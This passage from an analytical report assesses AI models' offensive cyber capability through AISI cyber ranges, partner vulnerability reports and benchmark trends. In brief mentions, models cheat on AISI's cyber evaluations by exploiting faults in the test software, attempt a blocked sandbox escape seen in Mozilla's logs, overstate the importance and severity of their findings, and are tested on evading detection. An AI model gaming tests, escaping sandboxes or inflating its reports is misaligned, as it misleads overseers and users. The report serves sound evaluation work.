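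- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.
- The models had no internet access.

Because of the mistake, the 12 successes in 12 attempts are mainly evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do once it is inside a network. Without the mistake, they would have been strong evidence that the model could break into a well-secured network from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

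AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so early access to OpenAI's models, at least, had resumed after the autumn dispute. The test is not evidence that access to Anthropic's models had also resumed. As of 4 December, no one had published a Zero Energy result for any Mythos model, though AISI said it expected to test other companies' models in future.

An estimator therefore has no direct evidence on whether Mythos 5.2 could solve it. It would be surprising if only OpenAI's models could, given that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in the same month. But AISI has not published results for both Mythos 5.2 and an Astra model on the same range, so assuming they have the same success rate would be a guess.

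### How test conditions bias the results

The direction of a bias depends on what someone is estimating. In the table, that is the chance that a patient, well-funded attacker with full access to the model would succeed against a real company.

| Condition | Where it applies | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| No people responding to the attack | All three ranges | Too high |
| The model starts inside the network | All three ranges, by mistake in Zero Energy | Too high for an attack from outside; fair for an attacker with a foothold |
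| A planted weak route | The Last Ones | Too high |
| Shortcuts that exist only in the test | Possible in any test | Too high |
| A limit on tokens | The capture-the-flag tasks and the spring ranges | Too low |
| A simple harness | The capture-the-flag tasks, at least | Too low |
| No internet access | Zero Energy | Probably too low |
| An early checkpoint | The April test of Mythos Preview | Too low |
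| A small network | All three ranges | Unclear, since there are fewer ways in but less to search |
| Safeguards off | Zero Energy | None for this attacker; too high for a user of the public model |

The lack of defenders could matter more than everything else in the table. As an invented example, suppose that each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 3% chance that somebody would notice the intruder and shut them out. The chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed would be $0.97^{32}$, or about 38%, so a 60% success rate would fall to 23%. If the chance of detection were 10% per step, the success rate would fall to 2%. A model that knew about the defenders could move more quietly, but that would take time and might rule out some routes.

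Some evidence on how well models evade detection comes from the testing firm Irregular, which compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on small, separate challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for Sol. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. AISI found a large gap between the same two models on Zero Energy. That improvement was probably real, but it may not have included much improvement at staying hidden, and a range without human defenders can't show whether it did.

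Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas AISI found that Astra solved Zero Energy every time and considered that target well secured. These results seem to conflict, probably because the two testers mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, but it had no security team and accidentally gave the models a head start. AISI's success rate is therefore not a reliable guide to how Astra would perform against targets that Irregular would call fully hardened.

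RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber tests should include active defenders for this reason. AISI has said since April that it intends to build ranges with active defenders. Until it publishes results from one, how much to discount a model's test performance to account for human defenders remains a matter of judgement.

Token limits, by contrast, can make a model look less capable than it is, and the evidence for this is better. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. The original score on the sixth task therefore reflected the limit as much as the model's ability. AISI uses the limit to keep results comparable over time, and it says that the limit and its simple harness understate what models can do.

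In a later study, AISI found that raising such limits changes both the models' measured ability and how quickly they appear to improve.

Cheating is harder to correct for. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the hidden string through a fault in the testing software, the score is too high, because a real target has no such fault. The score is fair if the model uses a weakness that the designers overlooked but that real networks share, since that is a legitimate attack. Telling the two cases apart requires reading the records of the runs.

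AISI described the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right for the models' technical ability in that environment, since a longer attempt or a better harness could only have helped. But the danger to a typical company could be lower than the results suggest, because the environment left out the people who might have stopped the attack.

The limited budgets and the missing defenders affect different terms in the threat expression. The range results give a cautious estimate of $C$ for an attacker who is already inside the network. The chance that defenders intervene belongs mostly in $F$, with a smaller discount for Zero Energy because its score already reflects automated controls. There is no reason to expect the two effects to roughly cancel out. AISI's success rates are probably too low for attacks on a company that nobody is monitoring, and could be far too high for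 attacks on one with an alert security team.

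## Weighing reports from partner organisations

AISI's ranges test whether a model can break through a network, but they provide little evidence of how often it finds unknown flaws in real products. Partners have better evidence because they ran Mythos Preview on their own code and had to fix what it found. Anthropic's April evidence didn't compare the zero-day searches with an earlier model. Partners' reports could provide that comparison, but few do, because most partners changed their tools, budget and model at about the same time.

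### Large counts of new flaws

Mozilla published the most detail. An early version of Mythos Preview found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high-severity bug is one that an ordinary action, such as visiting a web page, can trigger. Mozilla bases the rating on the kind of crash and generally doesn't build an exploit to check it.

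SecurityWeek had inferred that many of the 271 were minor, because the official advisory credited only three CVEs to Claude. Anthropic's red team had found those three separately. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally, and in that release it put 316 of them under three other CVE numbers.

Mozilla gave no false-positive rate. It wrote that early trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false reports to be practical, and that its newer harness has the model write and run a test case for each suspected bug. The work still took a lot of effort, with more than 100 people contributing code. In the harness logs, Mozilla also saw many attempts at a kind of sandbox escape that an earlier design change had blocked, so hardening works against this model.

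Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla post quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. The Mythos figure is about twelve times as high, but the model wasn't the only thing that changed. After Anthropic sent a first batch of bugs in February, Mozilla built its own harness and ran many copies in parallel, and it credits both the harness and the models. Its security fixes had already risen from 20 or 30 a month in 2025 to 60 or 70 in February and March, before reaching 423 in April. To isolate the contribution of Mythos, Mozilla would have to run Opus 4.6 in the April harness on the same version of Firefox.

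*Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (Klarich, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 of its products and published 26 CVEs covering 75 issues, compared with fewer than five CVEs in a usual month. It also reports that attackers were not exploiting any of the flaws. The company didn't break the flaws down by severity, though it said some minor ones became serious when combined.

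The size of the increase depends on whether it is measured in CVEs or vulnerabilities. The increase in CVEs is at least fivefold, while Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) compared 75 vulnerabilities with a usual five to ten. Both measures compare a first full scan of every product with an ordinary month. A first scan finds flaws that have accumulated for years, so later scans should find fewer even if the model stays the same.

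Palo Alto Networks also used Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber but did not report how many flaws each model found. About 30% of the models' reports were false positives, though the rate varied widely with the context that staff supplied. Klarich told Axios that the models produced working exploits more than 70% of the time, but he did not give the number of attempts. He also said the company had spent "a tremendous amount of time" on its harness.

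### Comparisons with earlier models

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, tried Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories. Its report, *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), contains no count of flaws. Anthropic wrote in its May progress report that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and that Cloudflare's team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

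Cloudflare's most useful observation is that other models, run in the same harness, found "a fair number" of the same bugs but tended to stop before proving that an attacker could use them. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a working exploit. This supports a large gain in exploit development and a smaller one in discovery, although Cloudflare didn't name the other models or say how many of the same bugs they found. The harness took considerable engineering. About 50 agents searched at once, each on a narrow task, and a separate agent tried to disprove their findings.

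*Building AI defenses at scale*, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published on launch day, describes Mythos Preview as more productive than earlier models and less in need of guidance from engineers. It also says the model found "additional opportunities to strengthen our code" in important code that other AI tools were already reviewing continuously. That phrase could cover anything from a critical zero-day to a minor code cleanup. The statement gives no counts, severities or false-positive rate, so the finding is of almost no use in estimating the threat.

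XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests (authorised attacks on a customer's systems), ran the best-controlled comparison. It uses old versions of open-source web applications with known flaws, and a model passes a case only if it demonstrates a working way to exploit the flaw within 80 actions. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code.

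How much a 42% cut in misses increases the number of flaws found depends on how many Opus 4.6 missed. If Opus 4.6 missed half the flaws, Mythos Preview would find 71% instead of 50%, an increase of about two fifths. If Opus 4.6 missed only a fifth, Mythos Preview would find 88% instead of 80%, an increase of about a tenth.

The result also depends on how the tester defines an equal budget. Mythos Preview was clearly the best model XBOW had tried for the same number of output tokens, but not for the same money, because XBOW expected it to cost five times as much as an Opus model. The comparison by cost matters more for a threat estimate because attackers have to pay for the model, although the price of Mythos models has since fallen by about two thirds.

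XBOW had ten people test the model, and some of their results were unfavourable. Mythos Preview correctly judged whether a script was safe to run on a customer's site in 77.8% of difficult cases, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. Ziegler also found that Mythos Preview overstated the practical importance of its findings. When Anthropic summarised XBOW's evaluation ten days later, it quoted the praise for precision per token but left out the comparison by cost.

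### A heavily audited target

curl is a small open-source program for transferring data, and its code runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos, but the access never arrived. Somebody who already had the model scanned curl instead and sent a report on 6 May.

The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and its report listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives that described documented behaviour, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, saw no evidence that Mythos found flaws to a "particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools, and called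 the excitement mainly marketing. He acknowledged that the model might be slightly better, or much better on other code.

curl is a hard test because the easy flaws had gone. In the previous eight to ten months, AI tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, including perhaps a dozen published vulnerabilities. That also makes it an informative test. On code that nobody has scanned, a strong model and a mediocre one may both report hundreds of flaws, many of them the same. On curl, the other tools had already removed what they could find, so anything new from Mythos was close to a direct measurement of added capability in discovery.

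The measurement is rough. If a scan like this finds one flaw, the average over many such scans could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to more than five. Stenberg didn't give the token budget, and the comparison is between a single scan and months of work by several tools.

Curl still had many flaws when Mythos scanned it in May, so a lack of flaws doesn't explain the low count. Within weeks the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, and its total for 2026 had reached 81 by November. Researchers using AI had sent in many of the reports. The May scan missed flaws that other people and tools went on to find. This is evidence against the idea that one pass by Mythos finds everything, but it doesn't show how Mythos would have done with as much total effort as those other searches.

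In November curl received a second set of findings from Anthropic, through a free scanning service for open-source projects. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the project confirmed five of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities, all low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and four were not real problems. The false-positive rate was therefore 9% if only those four count as false positives, or 89% if the ordinary bugs count too. Anthropic does not seem to disclose which model the service uses, and curl had recently made its criteria for a vulnerability stricter, so comparing the two scans does not show whether the models improved.

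### Separating the model from the spending

Epoch AI looked for a wider pattern in published CVEs. At 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview, the number of high- or critical-severity CVEs was 2.42 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.62 times the baseline in May. Epoch AI expected these figures to grow because organisations often publish a CVE some time after finding the flaw.

The difficulty is that these organisations were probably also searching much harder. The number of finds is the search effort multiplied by the yield, meaning the finds per unit of effort:

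$$\frac{\text{finds now}}{\text{finds before}} = \frac{\text{effort now}}{\text{effort before}} \times \frac{\text{yield now}}{\text{yield before}}$$

If the organisations put in twice as much effort in May as in 2025, the yield per unit of effort rose by a factor of 3.62 / 2 = 1.81. If they put in 3.62 times as much effort, the yield did not rise, and the whole increase came from searching more. Both effort figures are illustrative assumptions.

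Doubling the effort usually turns up fewer than twice as many flaws, because the easy ones are found first. If doubling the effort multiplied the number found by only 1.6, the yield would have risen by a factor of about 2.3 instead of 1.81. But any competent model gives an unusually good yield when an organisation first scans old code with AI. A better harness also raises the yield, so even the corrected increase would not be due to Mythos alone.

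Other organisations provide a crude control group. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that CVEs from all publishers rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. If the 21 organisations would have had the same rise without Mythos, a factor of 2.5 remains unexplained. However, the two figures cover different periods and severities, and AI tools probably also contributed to the general rise.

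To replace the assumptions with data, an estimator needs each organisation's monthly token use and spending on each model, its staff hours, the amount of code it scanned, and the tool that found each flaw. Anthropic must have some of this, since it counts partners' use against their credits. The promised credits average as much as $2 million for each of about 50 partners, so a large increase in effort is likely. Anthropic's May report didn't disclose how much of the credit partners had used.

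Until then, the best check is a test that holds the targets fixed. Epoch AI notes that on Anthropic's June crash test, the public Opus 4.8 scored 61.5% and Mythos Preview scored 76.7%. So Mythos Preview caused about a quarter more crashes, which suggests that yield rose by much less than the CVE counts did. Epoch AI also considered the gain in discovery on a fixed budget unclear, and thought the improvement might lie mostly in fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws matter.

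### Anthropic's progress reports

On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic did not list each partner's total, so outsiders can't tell whether a few companies account for most of the flaws. They also can't tell how partners decided which flaws were critical.

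Anthropic gave much more detail on its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% of the checked flaws to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

Software maintainers gave lower severity ratings than Claude did, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which compared ratings in Anthropic's public ledger of these findings. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. The contractors who agreed exactly with the model on 89% of reports in April were therefore a poor guide to how maintainers would rate later findings. An estimator should reduce any count of severe flaws that relies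 on the model's own ratings, perhaps by about 40%.

Critics more often point to how few of the flaws have been fixed. In June the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of them had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November the ledger project had grown to 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed and 1,654 as duplicates.

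Schneier is right that outsiders need more detail. But the small number of fixes is only weak evidence that the model is poor, because some overloaded maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to slow down. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software. It therefore omits any flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own product and quietly repairs.

### Who publishes, and what they leave out

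Anthropic chose the partners and gave them free credits, so they are not a random sample of software makers and have a reason to report favourably. They also decide whether to publish, and only a handful of the roughly 50 early partners have published in any detail.

Confidentiality limited what partners published early on. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that there was never a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, but that partners had asked for confidentiality and Anthropic had written it into their contracts. The partners worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. In mid-May Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, the media or the public, as long as they followed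 responsible-disclosure norms. XBOW and Palo Alto Networks published that week, and Cloudflare a few days later. Since then, a partner's silence is more likely to be its own choice than a contractual duty.

Several partners also sell protection against the threat they describe. Palo Alto Networks warned in May that organisations had three to five months before attacks using AI-built exploits became normal, and recommended its own products in the same post. By August it was selling a service that uses Mythos 5 (Palo Alto Networks, 2026), and Anthropic was helping other security companies build the model into their products. These companies' continued interest in the model is some evidence that it is useful, but it also gives them a larger stake in the model's reputation.

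Even an honest report can overstate what an attacker would find if the partner had access to private source code. This matters less for Firefox and curl because their code is public, and an attacker with Mythos could search it much as Mozilla did. When XBOW measured part of this effect, its models did worse without the source code, but worse still without access to the running website, which an attacker normally has.

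The partners' harnesses are a smaller advantage than they look. Cloudflare described its harness stage by stage, and Cisco published a specification for a system like its own. A skilled group of attackers could build something similar, though a beginner would find it much harder.

### When a partner report should move an estimate

A report is strong evidence only if the partner would have been unlikely to publish it about a slightly improved model. Mozilla would probably have announced a record number of fixes after putting any good model into its new harness. A partner report should therefore move an estimate of added capability substantially only if it meets four conditions:

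- Both models searched the same version of the same target.
- Both had the same budget, preferably in money, and a harness that suited them.
- The control was an earlier model that attackers could already use.
- The partner counted every finding, including rejected reports, duplicates and flaws that both models found.

| Report | Same target | Same budget | Earlier model as control | All findings counted |
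|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Different releases of one browser | No | Opus 4.6 | Accepted bugs only |
| Palo Alto Networks | No, a full scan against a usual month | No | None | Accepted flaws and a rough false-positive rate |
| Cloudflare | Apparently | Same harness, spending not given | Unnamed models | No |
| AWS | Not stated | Not stated | Unnamed models | No |
| XBOW | Yes | Yes, measured in several ways | Opus 4.6 | Yes, within the benchmark |
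| curl | Same project, after earlier fixes | Not stated | Other AI tools, used earlier | Yes, for claimed vulnerabilities |

XBOW's report is the only one that meets all four criteria. It covers known flaws in web applications, so it should have the most influence on estimates for that kind of target. The curl report deserves some weight even though its budget is unknown, because curl's maintainers had no product to sell and published the failures. Cloudflare's account supports the gain in exploit development but can't be used to measure it. The Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks counts strongly suggest that $C$ is high for a well-equipped team with source code, but they are poor evidence about $\Delta C$.

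A partner could produce the missing evidence fairly cheaply. It would freeze one version of its code, spend the same amount searching it with Mythos and with an older model, and have reviewers judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them. Mozilla is well placed to do this, since it says swapping models in its harness is trivial.

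## Placing the model on a trend of benchmark scores

Until a partner runs that kind of comparison, outsiders can compare models using published benchmark scores. But some models have scores on older tests and others only on newer ones, and most people can't run Mythos to fill in its missing scores. In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI, and used it to measure how far Mythos Preview was above the trend of earlier models.

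### Putting scattered scores on one scale

The Cyber-ECI is a modified version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers AI ability in general. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method puts models and benchmarks on a common scale and doesn't need every model to have taken every test. Each score is a logistic function of the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty:

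$$s_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k_b(\theta_m-\beta_b)}}$$

Here $s_{m,b}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The model's ability is $\theta_m$, the benchmark's difficulty is $\beta_b$, and $k_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The values of $\theta_m$, $\beta_b$ and $k_b$ are the ones that best fit all the published scores at once. Only differences between ability and difficulty matter, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

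Suppose, with invented numbers, that $k_b$ is 1 for every test and an old test has a difficulty of 0. A public model scores 73% on it, so the model's ability is 1. The same model scores 12% on a new test, so the new test has a difficulty of 3. A restricted model has taken only the new test and scored 50%. Its ability is therefore 3, and the formula predicts a score of 95% on the old test.

The estimator needs a trend to express the restricted model's lead in months. If the leading models had been gaining 0.2 units of ability a month, and the trend predicted an ability of 1.6 on the restricted model's release date, a model with an ability of 3.0 would be 1.4 units above the trend, or seven months ahead.

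The formula also shows how saturation narrows the gap between models' scores. A better model, with an ability of 4, would score 98% on the old test and the restricted model 95%, a difference that a few badly written tasks could hide. On the new test, they would score 73% and 50%.

### What the index found

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both estimates use the same trend line, so an error in the line would move them together. The overlap between the intervals is therefore little help in judging whether Mythos Preview was really better.

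Much of the lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, in which a model tries to steal funds from simulated smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain). Cybench and CyberGym contributed little because Mythos Preview had essentially saturated them. Several of the tests in the first comparisons with GPT-5.5 were also close to saturation, which helps explain why the two models looked equal in the spring. Some of those comparisons also used the weaker early checkpoint, which Epoch AI plots separately.

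A benchmark can be saturated below 100% if some of its tasks are impossible. Epoch AI set the ceiling for CyberGym at 95% because about 5% of its descriptions were too vague. It set the ceiling for ExploitGym at 65%, based on its creators' estimate that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow a full exploit. The choice of ceiling had little effect on the results as long as it was at least 50%.

The index is only partly independent of Anthropic, because AISI's ranges are the only one of its four main sources that comes from an outside tester. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, though ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts. SCONE-Bench is Anthropic's own test.

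The SCONE-Bench data also seem to be mismatched. Epoch AI gave Mythos Preview 100%, based on a remark that it had exploited every vulnerability tested. In Cheng and colleagues' post, that remark refers to a new version with 12 contracts, whereas most of the other models' scores come from the original 405. The newer contracts could be harder or easier, so it isn't clear whether the mismatch raises or lowers the estimate. A perfect score is also a problem for the formula because it puts no upper limit on the model's ability.

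### Three tests that still separated the models

In April, Cheng and colleagues write, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview. Two appeared in May.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives a model a vulnerable copy of V8, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. V8's normal defences stay on, and a program does the grading. For example, to show that it can read protected memory, an exploit has to return a random number that the grader has just put there. Each attempt is limited to 300 turns, because a limit on spending or time would penalise expensive or slow models.

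Mythos Preview reached the top step, running an attacker's code, on 18 of the 41 flaws, or 21 when Cheng and colleagues included runs in which the harness prompted models that stopped too early. Of eight public models, only GPT-5.5 took control of the program, on one flaw, and it needed OpenAI's own command-line tool to then run code. The public models did best on one family of WebAssembly flaws and did not come close to an exploit on flaws in V8's compiler. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds. That breadth is probably the more important result, because two flaws accounted for nearly all the successes in the Firefox test.

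ExploitBench wasn't useful for long, because in September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100%. But noze's commentary on the launch, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, notes that the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The new flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have described some of the old ones. Either way, 100% on the original test doesn't mean that Astra can exploit any V8 flaw it is given.

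*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model, with its safeguards off, gets an input that triggers a flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit. The main results, shown here, are for targets with standard defences disabled.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
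| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Mythos Preview had the best total, but GPT-5.5 exploited nearly twice as many kernel flaws. An index with one number per model can't show that difference, which would matter more than the total to someone defending Linux servers.

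Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, apparently because it stopped early. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. The totals exclude exploits that used a different flaw from the intended one. With those included, Mythos Preview captured the hidden string 226 times. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the higher count is arguably better for a threat estimate.

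The third test, CyScenarioBench, measures complete operations. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the firm studies real incidents, maps the decisions the attackers faced, and builds new simulated organisations around them. Some have employees who respond to deception, and monitoring tools that react to the intruder, which AISI's spring ranges lacked. The firm keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training. Irregular concedes that the environments are still artificial. The table gives the average share of runs that each model completed.

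| Model | Score | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0% | Irregular |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview | 29.2% | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 | 36.7% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | Irregular |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | Irregular |
| Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | Anthropic |

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* covers GPT-5.2-Codex, which did well on individual hacking tasks but did not complete any scenarios. The other two OpenAI scores come from Irregular's September assessment of Astra.

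It is debatable whether the two companies' scores are comparable. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular in June that figures from different developers were, but the footnote on Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 casts doubt on that for later scores. If the scores were still comparable in September, GPT-6 Astra had about twice Mythos Preview's score five months after the Glasswing launch. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the old trend, so a rival would have caught up sooner than that lead suggested.

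GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to place on the trend because both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time. That result sets a lower bound on their ability but doesn't show which model is more capable.

### Cyber time horizons

AISI measures progress in a different unit, the time a human expert would need to complete a task. It assigns a time to each of its capture-the-flag tasks, records how often a model solves tasks of different lengths, and estimates the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

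If the horizon of the best models grows exponentially, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

where $H_0$ is the horizon at the start and $d$ is the doubling time in months. AISI's estimate of $d$ has fallen quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at roughly eight months and called that an upper bound. In February 2026 the institute's estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first figure multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

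Part of the change comes from the choice of starting point. The earlier report covers models from early 2023 onward, while the 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. There are good reasons to treat these models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as a new era, but anyone who quotes the two figures as a simple acceleration is comparing different periods.

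Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both lines. In May AISI said it couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. Its test could hardly have settled this, because the longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The data therefore give a rough minimum for Mythos Preview's time horizon but tell us almost nothing about how much higher it could be.

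The earlier trend was otherwise robust. Leaving out any one model changed the estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software engineering, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The estimates of how long tasks take humans are weaker evidence, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

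I have found no later official doubling time to replace the February figure. In July UK AISI still described the two April models as among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed. Its later work on token limits suggests that any revised doubling time will depend on the limit used. AISI capped the published horizons at 2.5 million tokens per task because, without that cap, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

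Doubling times for different quantities aren't interchangeable either. Cheng and colleagues found that the simulated money Anthropic's models could steal on SCONE-Bench had recently doubled every 0.7 months. That total can jump when a model exploits a single valuable contract, and its doubling time doesn't measure how fast time horizons grow.

### Forecasting an untested successor

A trend is most useful for a model that no outsider has tested. Anthropic's CyScenarioBench scores make a good example, because they cover four versions of Mythos. Rearranging the formula for the index gives

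$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = k_b(\theta_m-\beta_b)$$

The left side is the log-odds of success. If ability rises steadily, the log-odds on one benchmark should rise in a straight line, even though the success rate flattens near 100%.

| Model | Months after 7 April | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 0 | 29.2% | −0.89 |
| Mythos 5 | 2.1 | 36.7% | −0.55 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 4.8 | 61.7% | 0.48 |
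| Mythos 5.2 | 7.1 | 76.3% | 1.17 |

A straight line through the first three points predicts 74% for Mythos 5.2, very close to its real score. But a line through only the first two predicts 48% for Mythos 5.1, which scored 61.7%, so the good forecast for Mythos 5.2 may have been partly luck.

Fitted to all four points, the line predicts a score of about 89% for a hypothetical successor released in early February 2027. The standard regression formula gives a 90% interval of roughly 79% to 94%. This interval is too narrow because it assumes that the line stays straight and that Anthropic used the same tasks from June to November. The test would also be close to saturated at 89%, so the score could greatly understate the successor's real ability.

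The assumption about the trend line matters most when a model has just jumped above it. Suppose a successor to Mythos Preview arrives 12 months later. If the seven-month lead was temporary, the successor should score where the old trend would be after 12 months. If the lead was permanent but progress then returned to its normal pace, it should score where the old trend would be after 19 months, or after 31 months if the pace also doubled. One point above the line is compatible with all three, so a forecast made in May should have covered the whole range. Later scores help only if the tests can also measure the older models. GPT-5.2-Codex's zero on CyScenarioBench shows that it was weak but not how weak, so we can't use that test to measure how steep the trend was before April.

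Differences in test set-up can look like progress too. GPT-5.5 solved 13.4% of ExploitGym in Wang and colleagues' tests, but OpenAI reported 25.95% for the same model, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. A longer time limit, a better harness or a different way of counting could explain the gap, which is three times as large as the one between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in Wang and colleagues' tests. A trend that mixed the two sources could therefore show GPT-5.5 overtaking Mythos Preview even though the model had not changed.

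Token budgets have a similar effect. UK AISI found that raising the budget on its ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Epoch AI therefore used only the 100-million-token runs, except for GPT-4o, which had a smaller budget but stopped improving long before reaching it. Analysts can't choose between runs this way on many other benchmarks, because the developer reports only one score from one set-up.

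### The missing test of discovery

Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber-ECI start from a known flaw, so the seven-month lead is mainly in exploit development. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Applying the seven-month lead to finding flaws would extend the trend to an ability that the index barely measures.

Two newer tests partly fill the gap. One is Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery, in which, according to Pogorelec, models try to find 1,829 published vulnerabilities again. Mythos 5.2 already scores 89.6%, close to the maximum, and a model may remember some of the vulnerabilities from its training.

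Irregular's *FrontierCyber* avoids both problems by using real products with their defences in place, no planted flaws and no hints about where to look. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group, so there is plenty of room to measure later models. However, some challenges need a new vulnerability while others can be solved with a known one, so the total mixes discovery with exploit development. Sol did slightly better on the challenges labelled hard (17%) than on those labelled easy (14%), which suggests Irregular's predictions of difficulty are not very reliable.

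The published comparison covers only the two OpenAI models. The closest evidence on how well Mythos 5.2 finds new flaws is a comment from Mozilla's Brian Grinstead, quoted by Pogorelec, that it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery metrics on Firefox. Earlier campaigns had left fewer and subtler bugs to find, which makes the result more impressive, but Grinstead didn't give the counts or budgets.

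## Using public models as stand-ins

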